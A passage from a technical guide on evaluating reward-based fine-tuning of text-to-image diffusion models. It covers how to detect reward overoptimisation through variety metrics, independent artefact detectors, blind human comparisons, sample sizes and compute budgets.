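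TRAILMIX also shows how to test a reward before any fine-tuning. The user sets a target for the average ImageReward score, and a higher target makes selection stricter. Raising the target from 1 to 1.5 lowered scores on all three benchmarks' own checks. Two of the drops were less than a point, but the T2I-CompBench++ score fell from 50.7 to 46.1. The results were mixed with shorter, less accurate previews. If stricter selection with a reward already lowers independent scores, long training on that reward is risky.

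### Test for variety and faults

Variety needs its own measure. One option is to generate $K$ images per prompt and average the distance $d$ between every pair:

$$V = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(y_i, y_j)$$

A general image-recognition network such as DINOv2 can supply the distances. Dividing $V$ by the base model's value gives the share of variety that remains. In GARDO's experiments, training on GenEval without a penalty left 71% of the base model's diversity score. The network that measures variety should be independent of the training. GARDO rewards distance as measured by DINOv3, so measuring variety with DINOv3 would favour GARDO.

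TRAILMIX gives another example of a loss that quality scores don't show. With its usual adaptive selection, an average of 1.95 of the four starting images had descendants at the end, compared with 1.06 with very strong selection. The GenEval score was 56.3 in both cases. Gourabathina and colleagues note that counting the starting images that survive isn't the same as measuring visual variety.

A test for artefacts should begin by checking the detector on images from the generator under test. Hong's 202 pairs of clean and faulty images are a good model for this check. If the detector supplied part of the reward, the test should use a different detector or human raters, who can mark faults without knowing which model made each image. With 200 images per model, a rise in faulty images from 20% to 30% would be about 2.3 standard errors, so this sample size is enough to detect a serious problem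 but not a small one.

The unfinished images can also help explain a fault. *GRPO-Guard* compares the clean images that the base model and an overoptimised model predict at different points in denoising. At high noise, the overoptimised model already predicted a simple layout, such as a dog and a table with little background. At the end, it left noise that the base model would have removed. The missing background and the grain therefore came from different stages of denoising.

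### Let people settle disagreements between judges

A fall in a held-out score is a warning, but people may still prefer the new images. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on easy shapes, HPSv2.1 and the aesthetic score fell while most other scores rose. They asked people to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model on 160 prompts unrelated to the shapes task. The fine-tuned model's images won 71.6% of the time (95% interval 65.9% to 77.1%).

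However, these prompts mostly test whether an image follows instructions, while the HPSv2.1 score had fallen on prompts for art and illustration. The human result therefore doesn't show that HPSv2.1 was wrong. The human raters should see some of the prompts on which the judges disagree.

A test with more votes can detect smaller differences in win rate. With $n$ independent votes, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. *GRPO-Guard* reports a human comparison on 100 pairs, which gives a margin of roughly 10 points with one vote per pair. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% requires about 780 votes.

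Raters shouldn't know which model made each image, and the order should be random. Comparing a new method with an older one, as *GRPO-Guard* does, shows which is better but not whether either improves on the base model. To detect reward hacking, raters should compare the final checkpoint with both the base model and an earlier checkpoint. If the final checkpoint loses to the base model, the result meets the formal definition of reward hacking. If it beats the base model but loses to the earlier checkpoint, training went on too long.

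### What a small laboratory can afford

Repeated training takes the most compute. By Chen and colleagues' figures, the first stage takes about 68 GPU-hours on H200 chips, and the second takes about 37 in the text setting and 59 in the GenEval setting. The full set of runs would take roughly 3,100 GPU-hours if both methods share a first stage. Testing one set of budgets in the text setting, with three seeds and both methods, would take about 430. A developer who only wants to know whether a fine-tuned model beats its base model can leave out the second method, which reduces the total to about 315.

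The evaluation itself takes much less compute than training. A reasonable minimum is 200 new prompts with four images each, for the base model and six checkpoints. That makes 5,600 images, fewer than the ReCAST runs generate in five training steps. Each evaluation image takes 40 denoising steps, compared with 25 in training, so the total sampling work equals that of about eight training steps, or up to twice that with classifier-free guidance.

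Two automatic judges are enough for this version, provided neither influenced training. If PickScore is the reward, ImageReward and a general vision-language model are sensible choices. The same images are enough to compute the deviations, transfer ratios and measure of variety. One person can then compare 200 pairs without knowing which model made which image, and mark any faults. At 20 seconds a pair, this takes a little over an hour. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the test can detect serious damage or a large improvement but will often miss a true win rate of 55%.

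A laboratory that has the budget for only one training run should say so and draw no conclusions from small differences. If the budget allows a little more, a second training seed is more useful than a fifth preference model. In the ReCAST runs, the extra seeds revealed failures that did not show in the training reward.
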